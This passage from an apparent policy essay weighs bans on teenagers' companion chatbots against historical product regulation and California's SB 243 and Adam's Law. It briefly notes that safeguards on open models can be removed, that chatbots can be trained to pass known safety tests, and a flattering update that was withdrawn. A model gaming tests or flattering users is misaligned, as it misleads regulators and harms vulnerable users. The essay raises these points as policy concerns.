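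Geist argues that the substitutes for banned chatbots would be much worse than those for banned social media. He writes that a teenager who cannot use ChatGPT is likely to move to foreign services with no safety teams or to open models on a laptop, and so lose the suicide-prevention measures that large companies provide. Anyone with the right skills can remove an open model's safeguards or make it as warm as they like, without an account or age check. But running a model at home takes effort and a suitable computer. If 2 percent of former users did it and the average harm per user was ten times as high, their harm would equal 20 percent of the original total. That would be serious, but a ban that prevented most of the other harm would still reduce the total.

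A substitute can also be better than the banned product. In the University of British Columbia's trial, texting a fellow student eased loneliness and texting a chatbot did not. If some children who lose a chatbot message their friends instead, the ratio for them is below 1, and the ban helps them even if their screen time stays the same.

Nobody has measured what share of children would stop using chatbots for companionship under a ban on companion chatbots, instead of switching to another service, or how harmful the substitutes would be compared with the banned products. A regulator could roughly estimate the relative harm before the law takes effect by running the same safety tests on the banned products and on the services children would probably choose next. Measuring the share who stop requires surveying the same children before and after the ban, as in Australia, and asking about general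 assistants as well as companion apps.

### Replies to the evidence of evasion

Supporters of bans reply that an imperfect limit still reduces exposure. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the Australian government responded to the study by comparing its ban to minimum drinking ages. Many teenagers drink despite those laws, but few people conclude that shops should sell them beer. The study by Barnes and colleagues gives some support to the claim that bans reduce exposure, since daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds while it rose among those over 16, whom the ban does not cover. The drinking-age comparison works well if the substitute is no worse than the original, but it is weaker where a child who can't buy one company's product can get a riskier one free in a few minutes.

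Another reply is that norms change before behavior does. The share of Australian children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 percent, although use had hardly changed. eSafety describes cultural change as one of the law's aims. To test how far norms would have to change, Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bans Fail*, surveyed 746 Australian teenagers four months after the law took effect. They found that only about one in four 14- and 15-year-olds complied. According to BFI's *Why Bans Fail* (2026), a summary from the University of Chicago, compliance would have to reach about two-thirds before young teenagers considered it worthwhile. Below that point, a teenager who obeys mainly loses touch with friends who don't. In Harvard Gazette's *Would social media ban for children work here* (2026), Cass Sunstein, one of the researchers, suggests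 changing social norms and offering incentives.

Companion chatbots may be different, because a girl who gives one up doesn't lose access to her friends. That should make a ban easier to obey than a social media limit. But peer pressure would do less to enforce it, since many young people who confide in a chatbot tell nobody, so their friends would not notice whether they had stopped.

A ban can also apply to the companies between a chatbot and its users, such as payment processors and app stores. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard cut off Pornhub after press reports of abuse videos, and within days the site removed most of its library. Companion apps that depend on subscriptions would be similarly vulnerable. App stores could check a user's age once for every app, as a 2025 Texas law would have required. A federal judge blocked the law that December, before it took effect, and compared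 it to making every bookstore check customers' ages at the door. Neither method would work on a free website or a model run on a home computer, but most fourteen-year-olds probably get their apps from a store.

Stricter age checks also reduce privacy, mostly for adults, because a company has to examine everyone to keep out minors. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of government identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age. Errors in the checks lead companies to collect more documents. If a face scan wrongly judged 1 percent of 40 million adults to be minors, 400,000 people would have to prove their age in some other way. A speaker in Burns (2026), *Should we ban kids from AI chatbots*, points out that children are especially likely to have no government identification.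 *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, opposes age verification for chatbots partly because of the burden on adults.

Rules like New York's on deletion and anonymous checks can reduce this problem. Chatbot companies can also avoid asking most users for documents by estimating their age from what they write and when they write it. But that requires software to analyze every user's private conversations, including those of adults who use a chatbot because they don't want anyone else to know what they are going through.

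## What earlier product bans show about slow or uncertain harm

New York's ban on companion features is too new for anyone to know whether it is a mistake. Several older rules about slow or uncertain harm, covering food additives, asbestos, lead in petrol (gasoline) and baby walkers, have been in place long enough to judge.

### Saccharin and the Delaney Clause

The Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958 as part of a law on food additives, bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from treating an additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals that eat it. Congress passed a matching clause for colorings in 1960. Each clause bans a category of substances defined by a test result. Someone must show that a substance causes cancer in some animal, but the dose the animal ate and the risk to people don't matter.

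There was a reason to ignore the dose. Suppose an ordinary amount of an additive gives cancer to 1 animal in 10,000. In a group of 50 rats, the chance of seeing even one such tumor is about 0.5 percent, so laboratories feed rats enormous doses to make any effect visible. In 1958 nobody could reliably use the results at those doses to estimate the risk from the amount people eat, and Congress did not let the agency rely on a guess.

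The FDA used the 1958 law to ban cyclamates, a family of artificial sweeteners, in 1970, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin's mostly sweet following* (2010). In 1977 it proposed banning saccharin too, because male rats developed more bladder cancer when saccharin made up 5 to 7.5 percent of their diet. News On 6's *Saccharin Dropped From Cancer List* reports that some people compared this to drinking 800 cans of diet soda a day for life. Because cyclamates were already gone, the ban would have left American dieters and diabetics with no low-calorie sweetener, and about a million people protested. Congress suspended the ban, required a warning label instead, and kept renewing the suspension.

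Later studies of people who used saccharin found no link to bladder cancer, and the FDA withdrew its proposed ban in 1991. According to OEHHA, California's health hazard agency, the International Agency for Research on Cancer concluded in 1999 that saccharin causes tumors in rats by a mechanism that doesn't apply to humans, because their urine is different. The federal National Toxicology Program took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000. Later that year President Clinton signed a law ending the warning label requirement, according to KUNC's *saccharin sweet now comes without hazardous baggage* (2010).

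Some scientists still objected. *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted*, from the Center for Science in the Public Interest, notes that the program's advisers had voted 4 to 3 against delisting in 1997. According to the National Institutes of Health, the industry group that asked for the delisting had also benefited from a change in the criteria, which now let reviewers consider how a substance causes cancer. But that was reasonable to consider, and most experts now think saccharin is harmless at the amounts people eat.

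The Delaney Clause would have banned saccharin, which probably hurt nobody, if Congress had not stepped in. The result was a lesser harm, a misleading label that lasted 23 years. Congress acted because millions of adults used saccharin and noticed that they were about to lose it. A legislature might not hear from users of companion chatbots in the same way, because a ban on use by minors would affect people too young to vote, many of whom have told nobody that they use one.

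### Red No. 3

The FDA took much longer to apply the same clause to Red No. 3, a cherry-colored dye used in candy, cakes and some medicines. In experiments published in 1987, male rats that ate food containing up to 4 percent dye developed thyroid tumors. The FDA ended the dye's use in cosmetics and externally applied drugs in 1990, but it left in place a separate, permanent approval for food, so the dye remained legal in food for another 35 years.

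The Center for Science in the Public Interest and some twenty other groups petitioned the FDA to revoke the dye's remaining approvals, and it agreed in January 2025. It did so even though its order, in the Federal Register (2025), found that the dye meets the ordinary safety standard, "a reasonable certainty of no harm". The tumors appear to come from a hormonal change to which rodents are much more sensitive than people, and they did not occur in female rats, mice, gerbils or dogs. The FDA put the highest human intake at 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and the highest dose without the hormonal effect in male rats at 35.8. It calls this a 210-fold margin, although those two figures give about 143.

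Commenters asked the FDA to consider alternatives, and it replied that it had no discretion to do so. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court had already held that Congress meant the Delaney Clause to be "extraordinarily rigid" and that the FDA could not make an exception for tiny risks. One of the dyes in that case had an estimated lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 19 billion. If every American then alive had been exposed to that risk, there would have been about a 1 in 80 chance of a single extra cancer. After a similar ruling on pesticides in 1992, Congress took pesticide residues out of the clause.

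The ban on Red No. 3 takes effect for food on January 15, 2027, and for swallowed drugs a year later. It is almost certainly broader than safety requires, but this does little damage because manufacturers have other red dyes. The delay is more troubling. If the dye had been dangerous to people, they would still have been exposed to it for decades under a rule that left the agency no choice, because nobody made the agency apply it.

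### Asbestos

No one seriously disputed in 1989 that asbestos kills. That year, after ten years of work and an expert panel's review of more than a hundred studies, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a three-stage ban on almost all asbestos products. The EPA estimated that the ban would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if future lives were discounted as economists discount future money.

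The EPA issued its asbestos ban under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which let it restrict a chemical that posed an unreasonable risk but told it to use the "least burdensome" requirements that would give adequate protection. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The judges accepted that asbestos is toxic but found that the EPA had not shown that only a ban would give adequate protection.

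The EPA had compared no further regulation with a world without asbestos. It had not calculated how many lives labels or stricter workplace controls would save, or what they would cost. The court told the agency to start with the mildest option and work upward, and to ban asbestos only if every milder measure was inadequate.

The court also objected that the EPA had ignored the risks of substitutes. Plastic and iron pipe carried cancer risks too, and brakes made without asbestos might stop older cars less well. Brakes and similar products accounted for about three quarters of the lives the ban was expected to save, and the court might have upheld that part if the agency had considered whether the substitutes would cause more highway deaths. The criticism was fair, because a regulator can't know whether a ban helps without examining what people will use instead. The same problem arises when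 a teenager leaves a regulated chatbot for a worse one.

The EPA had also counted lives saved over only 13 years and treated later ones as an unquantified extra benefit. By that count, banning asbestos pipe would save three lives for $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million each. Asbestos cancers take decades to appear, so the short period left out much of the benefit and inflated the cost per life saved. The court was right to reject the method, but it also wanted the agency to discount each death from the date of injury rather than the date of exposure. At 3 percent a year, a death prevented thirty years from now counts as about 0.41 of a death prevented today. Discounting reduces the weight of any slow harm in this way, including an adult illness that began with chatbot use at fourteen.

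After this ruling, the act was long considered a dead letter (Rothschild 2024), and for many years the EPA did not use it to ban chemicals. The 1989 rule survived only as a ban on new uses of asbestos, according to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*.

The court is not to blame for every later asbestos death. In the 2000s, more than 2,500 Americans a year were dying of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, and most of them had breathed the fibers long before 1989. American asbestos consumption also fell from about 803,000 tons in 1973 to under 1,000 by the late 2010s, largely without a ban. Lawsuits caused much of that decline. By 2002, about 730,000 people had filed claims, which had cost companies and insurers some $70 billion, and many manufacturers had gone bankrupt.

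Harm-based liability therefore drove asbestos off most of the market, but only after several generations of workers had inhaled it. Those workers could also link their illness to the product more easily than families suing over chatbots can, because mesothelioma rarely has any other cause, while adolescent depression has many. In the formula (*q* − *p*)/*q*, the rate of mesothelioma with exposure, *q*, is many times the rate without it, *p*, so the probability that asbestos caused a given case is close to 1.

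Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016, and in March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported. The rule covers brakes, gaskets and the diaphragms that some chlorine plants use, and phases them out over periods ranging from months to years. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, reports that the agency considered reopening the rule in 2025 and decided against it that July.

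On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, which had overturned the 1989 ban, dismissed every challenge to the new one in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*. Industry groups had argued that the rule went too far, and a union and several health groups that it did not go far enough. The court held that none of them had properly shown standing, meaning an injury that entitled them to sue. The industry groups had not shown which companies were their members. A firefighters' local had cited data showing that firefighters die of mesothelioma at twice the usual rate, but the court considered its fear of greater risk too speculative. The local's position resembles that of the 6,332 people in *TransUnion* whose false alerts were never sent out.

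The 2024 asbestos ban is therefore in force, but no judge has decided whether it is sound, and the losing parties can still ask for a rehearing or go to the Supreme Court. The ban does not cover asbestos already in buildings. Other bans under the same act look less secure. In September 2026, another panel of the court threw out the EPA's 2024 rule on the solvent methylene chloride, partly for lack of substantial evidence, according to Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*.

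### Leaded petrol

The harm from leaded petrol more closely resembles the feared harm from chatbots, because it damaged children's minds gradually and parents could not see it happening. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, although people had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. A chapter on the subject in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* takes its title, "makes the mind give way", from a remark usually credited to the ancient Greek physician Dioscorides.

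In 1924 five workers died after exposure to the lead additive for petrol at a New Jersey refinery, and dozens more fell ill. The companies suspended sales while a committee appointed by the Surgeon General examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers. In 1926 the committee found no good grounds for prohibiting leaded petrol, provided that companies handled it safely, and recommended that research continue. It had looked for signs of poisoning in adults, so its findings could not have revealed a small loss of intelligence in children. The government left most of the further research to the industry, whose leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, maintained for the next forty years that anyone who thought the exhaust was dangerous should prove it.

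That evidence came in 1979, when Herbert Needleman and colleagues published *Deficits in Psychologic and Classroom Performance of Children with Elevated Dentine Lead Levels*. They measured lead in the baby teeth of Massachusetts schoolchildren. Teeth store lead for years, so they gave the researchers a record of past exposure. The 58 children with the most lead scored about 4.5 IQ points lower than the 100 children with the least, and their teachers more often rated them as distractible.

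The EPA ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol in 1973, and in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976) a federal appeals court upheld the order, five to four. The statute let the agency act against emissions that "will endanger" health, and the majority held that this meant a significant risk, without proof that anyone had been hurt. Average blood lead in Americans then fell from 12.8 micrograms per deciliter in the late 1970s to 2.8 around 1990. It fell in step with sales of leaded petrol, which was some of the best evidence that petrol had been a main source. The restriction therefore supplied much of the evidence needed to settle the question, although opponents of early bans argue that a ban prevents the experience that could do so.

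The United States ended sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. In *Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood* (2022), Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points, or about 0.17 standard deviations. Few people would notice such a loss in themselves, but if everyone lost the same amount, the share of people scoring below 70 would rise by about half, from 2.3 to 3.4 percent. Requiring proof allowed a serious harm to continue for half a century, and that harm was more than three times as large as the shift of 0.05 standard deviations that chatbot trials have so far been unable to rule out.

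### Baby walkers

A baby walker is a seat in a wheeled frame that lets a baby who can't yet walk push itself around the house. The injuries happen mostly on stairs and are easy to count, so the uncertainty was about the remedy rather than the harm. Canada and the United States chose different remedies.

Most Canadian retailers voluntarily stopped selling baby walkers in 1989, but families kept using imported and secondhand ones. A network of Canadian hospitals recorded 1,935 walker injuries between 1990 and 2002. In April 2004 Canada banned the import, advertisement and sale of walkers, including secondhand sales. The United States left walkers legal and changed their design. A voluntary industry standard in 1997 called for a walker to be too wide for an ordinary doorway or to stop at the edge of a step, and in 2010 federal regulators made a stricter version compulsory.

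*Infant Walker–Related Injuries in the United States* (2018), by Alycia Sims and colleagues, used a national sample of hospitals to estimate that 20,650 babies under 15 months needed emergency treatment for walker injuries in 1990. The number had fallen by 84.5 percent by 2003, before Canada banned walkers and before the compulsory American standard took effect. The yearly average was 22.7 percent lower in the four years after that standard took effect than in the four years before, and by 2014 the number was about 2,000. The standards don't account for the whole decline, because many parents had switched to stationary activity centers, which look like walkers without wheels.

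The Canadian figures come from selected hospitals, so they do not give a national rate to compare with the American one. But the American figures put an upper limit on how much better Canada's ban could have done. About 2,000 injuries among some 5 million American babies is 4 in 10,000. At that rate, about 190 Canadian babies would have needed emergency treatment in 2014. A perfectly effective ban would therefore have prevented about 190 more injuries a year than the American approach. It would have prevented fewer if some families evaded it by using old walkers.

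The Canadian ban was over-inclusive because it also covered families who live on one floor, but they probably lost little by it. In *Effects of Baby Walkers on Motor and Mental Development in Human Infants* (1999), Andrea Siegel and Roger Burton compared 109 infants and found that walker users sat, crawled and walked later and scored lower on tests of mental development. The parents had chosen whether to use a walker, so other differences between the families may explain the results. If walkers do slow development, the American standard doesn't prevent it, because a walker that stops at the stairs still keeps a baby off the floor as long as any other. New York's list of chatbot features has the same limitation, because it can remove only the dangers that legislators thought of.

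### How common are false alarms?

Saccharin and lead support opposite conclusions, and anyone can pick the case that suits them. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to avoid this problem by collecting 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as overreactions and comparing each with the current science. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted on it and there was now at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the feared risk did not exist.

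Only four of the 88 qualified. One was the warning label on saccharin. Another was the 1976 American campaign to vaccinate everybody against a swine flu that never spread, which reached about 40 million people and was suspended after reports of a rare nerve disease among them. The others were the long American reluctance to approve irradiated food and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn because of a feared crop disease. Hansen and Tickner classed 28 of the remaining cases as real risks and 32 as unresolved. In 11, no regulator had acted. The other 13 involved either other risks that the critics had left out or a trade-off between risks.

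The count supports the modest claim that critics often call a regulation needless when the danger was real. It does not show how often precautionary rules are mistaken, because the 88 cases came from critics' books and articles, not from a list of all such rules. The share of false alarms also depends heavily on the unresolved cases. Among the 32 cases with a settled answer, 4 were false alarms, or about 13 percent. If all 32 unresolved cases also turned out to be harmless, the share would be 36 of 64, or 56 percent.

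A ban can also keep a case unresolved. Once a product is off the market, companies have less reason to pay for studies of it and researchers have fewer users to follow. Cyclamates, one of the 32 unresolved cases, are still banned in American food after more than half a century, although many other countries allow them.

Critics also object that precaution deprives people of the benefits of whatever it restricts. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge this argument and describe the costs of their four cases as mainly economic. They add that other products or methods often filled the gap; better hygiene, for example, can partly replace irradiating meat. This answer works when a substitute exists, but it does little to address illnesses that a delayed product would have prevented, because nobody can identify the patients and critics cannot include them in a list of 88. The same is true of a lonely teenager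 who might have found help in a chatbot that nobody was allowed to build.

Liability can also take a useful drug off the market. The review counts Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug, as an alarm on which no regulator acted. But its maker withdrew it in 1983 because of the cost of defending lawsuits over birth defects, although the evidence of harm was weak and later studies largely cleared the drug. Courts applying the demonstrated-harm rule rightly rejected the users' claims, yet American women could not buy an approved equivalent until 2013.

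### Fixed products and changing ones

The products in these cases stayed the same while researchers studied them. The saccharin fed to rats in 1977 was the same chemical people were still using in 2000, so two decades of studies could add up to an answer. Lead did the same damage in 1930 as in 1970. Chatbots change faster than researchers can finish studying them, so a ban could outlast the defect that justified it, and a finding of no harm could be out of date within weeks. Researchers may never gather enough evidence about any one chatbot to correct a mistake about it, as they eventually did with saccharin and lead.

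Another reason a rule like the Delaney Clause would suit chatbots badly is that it would depend on whether a failure can happen at all, as California's vetoed "not foreseeably capable" test would have. Testers who push hard enough can make almost any model fail, much as toxicologists can make rats ill with a diet of 5 percent saccharin.

The baby walker standard carries over better. It set a test of what the product does, and a walker made in 2026 has to pass the same test as one made in 2010. A regulator could likewise run the same few thousand conversations on every new version of a chatbot. This would be less reliable than testing a walker, because a chatbot's replies depend on the user and on chance, while a walker behaves much the same at the top of the stairs whoever is sitting in it. A developer can also train a chatbot to pass a known set of questions without making it safer in other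 conversations.

Being easy to change is also an advantage of chatbots. A company that finds a harmful behavior in its chatbot can remove it from every copy overnight, whereas lead from exhaust is still in city soil and asbestos is still in school ceilings. This makes late correction easier and weakens the argument for banning early. But it does not help a child who has already spent three years with the faulty version, just as unleaded petrol did not restore IQ points to people who had grown up beside a highway in 1970. Needleman could still measure children's past exposure to lead because it remained in their teeth. The equivalent record for chatbots is the transcript, if the company has kept it.

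## Rules between a ban and proof of injury

The American standard for baby walkers falls between a ban and a rule that applies only after a child is injured. Other rules do too, and they differ mainly in who has to prove something and when. The table lists six of them, starting with the one that leaves most of the proof to the injured person.

| Rule | Who must prove what, and when | Real instance | Evidence it tends to produce |
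|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory damages | The injured person, after the harm, but not the size of the loss | California's SB 243 (2025) | Records of the company's breaches |
| Rebuttable presumption | The company, after the harm, once the claimant has shown enough | The EU's product liability directive (2024) | Internal documents, and studies that companies pay for in their defense |
| Recall | A public authority, while the product is on sale | Recalls of American cars | Reports of defects and accidents |
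| Duty of care with risk assessment and audit | The company, before release and at intervals afterward | California's Adam's Law (2026) | Safety tests and auditors' reports, mostly confidential |
| Approval before sale | The company, before anyone can buy the product | American drug approval | Controlled trials |
| Temporary ban | Nobody, until the ban ends | California's ban on chatbot toys (2026) | None, unless someone pays for a study |

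### Lightening the injured person's burden

Statutory damages are sums a law fixes in advance, so a person who wins does not have to prove the amount of the loss. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, uses them for companion chatbots. A company must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled, and must keep a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. If it knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" because of a violation can recover the actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus attorney's fees.

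Suppose a company never sends the reminders, and a fourteen-year-old talks to its chatbot for more than three hours on 40 evenings. She would recover at least $40,000 if each missed reminder is a violation, but the minimum would be $1,000 if they all count as one. SB 243 does not specify how to count them. To recover anything, she must prove that she was injured and that the missing reminders caused the injury. The statutory minimum means she does not have to prove what her lost sleep is worth in dollars, though that is probably the easiest part of her case.

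Illinois also dropped the requirement to prove injury. Its 2008 law on biometric data, such as fingerprints, sets damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued an amusement park that had taken her fourteen-year-old son's thumbprint without the required consent, and the Illinois Supreme Court held that she did not have to show any harm beyond the violation itself. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle claims under the same law. In 2023 the court ruled that every scan was a separate violation, which the burger chain White Castle estimated could cost it $17 billion. The legislature limited each person to one recovery the next year. Because plaintiffs don't have to prove harm under a rule like this, their lawsuits produce hardly any evidence of it.

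SB 243 should produce a little more data. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish the data. They must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thinking, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that the act doesn't define the phrase. Legislators removed an earlier draft's requirement for outside audits.

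Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes something in the injured person's favor, such as fault or causation, unless the company disproves it, so the company loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and covers medically recognized damage to psychological health. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, or its causal role, once the claimant shows it is likely, and the company can then try to prove otherwise. The court must also presume a defect if the company refuses to hand over relevant records, which gives companies a strong reason to disclose them.

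A cruder presumption would make companies pay for illnesses they did not cause. In the earlier example, a chatbot made 100 of its million users seriously ill, and another 1,900 users who fell ill would have done so without it. If a law presumed causation for every ill user and the company could not tell the two groups apart, the company would pay for 2,000 illnesses, 20 times the number it caused. New York's legislators seem to have had a similar worry when they dropped the presumption about self-harm from their bill.

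### Recall

A recall deals with a product that people already own. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a carmaker to fix a safety defect if it shows that the defect exists, without waiting for injuries. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) explains that most recalls are voluntary because a company that knows the agency could force one has good reason to act first. In December 2023, after the agency had examined nearly a thousand crashes, Tesla recalled about two million cars whose Autopilot software did too little to keep drivers attentive, and sent out the fix as a software update. Four months later, after more crashes in updated cars, the agency opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked.

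Chatbots are at least as easy to update. OpenAI in effect carried out a voluntary recall in April 2025 when it withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 42 state attorneys general wrote to thirteen AI companies that December and urged them, among other things, to recall products whose sycophantic or delusional output they could not stop. Bernstein notes that no American agency can order such a recall. An agency with that power would still need something to trigger a recall. A car crash leads to a police report, but nobody files a report when a teenager sees less of her friends. Recall therefore suits sudden failures, such as an update that starts encouraging self-harm, better than slow ones.

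### California's Adam's Law

Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on September 10, 2026. The Senate had passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Even OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing, supported it, Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The law's main duties begin on July 1, 2027.

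The act uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which covers any system that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", with some exceptions such as customer service bots. That probably includes general assistants. A company must either get the user's age from a signal supplied by the phone's operating system or app store, or apply the children's protections to everyone. The signal will be wrong if someone entered the wrong birth date when setting up the device. A company that excludes children avoids most of the other duties, so the act, like the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, gives cautious companies a reason to exclude teenagers.

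For part of the summer, the bill included a general duty of care that would have required companies to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of covered harm to a minor. Successive digests published by CalMatters show that legislators added this duty and then removed it. The enacted text requires a company to assess the risks to children and take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks the assessment identifies. This gives companies an incentive to assess risks less thoroughly, because they would then have fewer to mitigate.

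**Covered harm.** The assessment must deal with four kinds of harm caused by a child's use of the chatbot:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child"
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy
- unlawful discrimination

The word "severe" excludes most diffuse harm. A small rise in every child's depression score would not be severe harm to a typical child, however many children it pushed into illness. The phrase "reasonable child" could exclude more. If a product badly harmed only a small minority, a company could argue that those children were unusually fragile. A prosecutor could answer that a lonely fourteen-year-old is still a reasonable child. The easiest way to cover a girl's bad nights may be to classify lost sleep as physical harm, which does not have to be severe.

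A company must complete a risk assessment before it releases a new chatbot or substantially modifies an old one. It must summarize the results of "any evaluation" of each covered harm, describe its methods, cite the benchmarks and research it consulted, and explain why if it relied only on public benchmarks. The July version of the bill would have required more, including known vulnerabilities of children, differences between age groups, and data from actual use. Those requirements would have pushed companies toward studying children, whereas a company can meet the enacted ones largely by testing software. The public can see a child safety policy, but the act does not require the company to publish the assessment.

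Unless a parent with a linked account changes the default settings, a child's chatbot can't carry memories from one conversation to the next or send push notifications, and it must end a continuous session after an hour and stop after two hours in a day. The limits don't cover time of day, so a child could still use the chatbot for two separate hours after midnight. California's memory rule is better drafted than New York's because it exempts information needed for the child's safety, such as a nut allergy or a mention of suicide the week before.

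The act also restricts fourteen kinds of output, including encouraging self-harm, claiming to be capable of emotion, expressing romantic interest and discouraging a child from taking breaks. Most of them resemble New York's list, but a company only has to take "reasonable measures" to prevent them, so a rare slip is not automatically a violation. California restricts praise only when it is excessive and "disproportionate to the context", so this restriction doesn't apply to the algebra tutor.

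The first outside audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before a company's first public release if that is later, and audits then follow every two years. A girl who was fourteen in December 2026 will be at least sixteen by then. Companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably addresses start-ups' complaints about cost, but it also covers many specialist companion services, almost certainly including Character.AI, whose platform sold for about $32 million. The company pays the auditor but can't make payment depend on the result. The attorney general receives a summary and may request the full report only "for cause", while the public sees only a high-level summary.

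**Researchers and records.** The later version drops the July version's process for giving researchers audit data, its yearly public report on the audits, and its 48-hour deletion default. Instead, if a company learns that its conversations with a child caused the child's death or serious self-harm, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. This preserves the best evidence about the most severe cases, but it doesn't help researchers study ordinary users.

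**Enforcement.** Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, without proving harm to the child. Counting by child avoids the uncertainty in New York's law. A company that negligently exposed 10,000 children to one kind of violation would owe at most $50 million. Families can sue only for "actual harm". A financial loss must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. They can sue over the crisis protocol, the default limits, the restricted outputs and some related safeguards, but not over a missing risk assessment or audit.

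A user who wins a suit under SB 243 recovers at least $1,000 for a violation, whereas Adam's Law lets a family sue over a financial loss only if it exceeds $1,000. Adam's Law also repeals SB 243's duties toward known minors, including the three-hour reminder. The repeal appears to take effect on January 1, 2027, six months before the replacement duties do, so during that time California may protect children from chatbots less than it did in 2026. SB 243's rules for all users, such as the suicide protocol, remain in force, as does the $1,000 minimum for breaking them.

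When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the enacted text lets a company connect the child to a crisis line instead of alerting a parent. The company must still try to tell a parent once it knows that serious self-harm has occurred. Press accounts make this duty sound firmer. Lecher, for example, wrote that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

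### One message under three rules

Suppose a lonely fourteen-year-old opens her chatbot one night in October 2027 and it tells her that it missed her today. She writes that nobody spoke to her at lunch, and it replies that she will always have it to talk to.

If she lives in New York, the attorney general has to prove that the chatbot sent the message and that the company either knew she was a minor or had not put her through an approved age check. The message suggests human emotion, implies a personal relationship and makes an emotional appeal, so it matches three of the twelve banned features. The company could show that she had passed such a check as an adult, or argue that one stray sentence isn't a "design feature".

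A California prosecutor has more to prove. The law restricts "claiming" to be capable of emotion, and a company could argue that "I missed you" implies a feeling without claiming one. The second message may be a better basis, because it arguably encourages the girl to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. The prosecutor must then show that the company failed to take reasonable measures, which a screenshot can't prove. If the company produces tests in which its filters stopped such lines in 9,990 of 10,000 simulated conversations with children, the prosecutor would need evidence that similar companies do much better, or that this one knew of the remaining failures and ignored them. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asked, in comments on New York's law that Levy quotes, "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A California court would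 have to consider that question and also how hard the company had tried to prevent the prohibited behavior.

If her parents sue under Adam's Law, they must prove everything the prosecutor would have to prove, and also that the violation harmed her. California courts generally reserve "serious emotional distress" for distress that an ordinary, reasonable person could not cope with. Months of sadness probably wouldn't qualify, but a breakdown that put her in hospital would. If her parents win, they can recover only actual damages and legal costs under this act.

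In an ordinary negligence suit, her parents must prove duty, carelessness, and both general and specific causation, and they could hardly do that with two messages. The company would say that she was already lonely, which is true. If the parents won, they could recover more, because a jury can award substantial sums for suffering and perhaps punitive damages.

Adam's Law could help plaintiffs show that a company was careless, but not that its carelessness caused their injury. California's Evidence Code presumes that a person who broke a safety statute failed to take due care, if the breach caused the kind of injury the statute is meant to prevent. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a prudent person trying to obey the law would have done.

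### Proof of safety before sale

Gaia Bernstein, writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wants to shift the whole burden of proof to companies by treating companion chatbots as health products. American regulators currently treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, but Bernstein wants them to judge it by its effect on health instead. Before launch, a company would have to show that its chatbot keeps within safety guardrails, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships. Chatbots already on sale would be subject to recall until their makers had shown the same.

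Her main economic argument is that a company that makes its chatbot less addictive on its own will lose users to its rivals. A common minimum standard would remove that disadvantage. She also argues that waiting is itself an experiment on every current user.

She adds that the bills people call bans are really recalls, because a company can return to the market with a safer product. This describes New York's law fairly well, since a company there can remove the twelve features and go on serving children. It fits the GUARD Act poorly, because that bill has no procedure for a company to prove that its companion is safe for minors. A product that simulates a friendship would stay barred to them even if the evidence showed it was safe.

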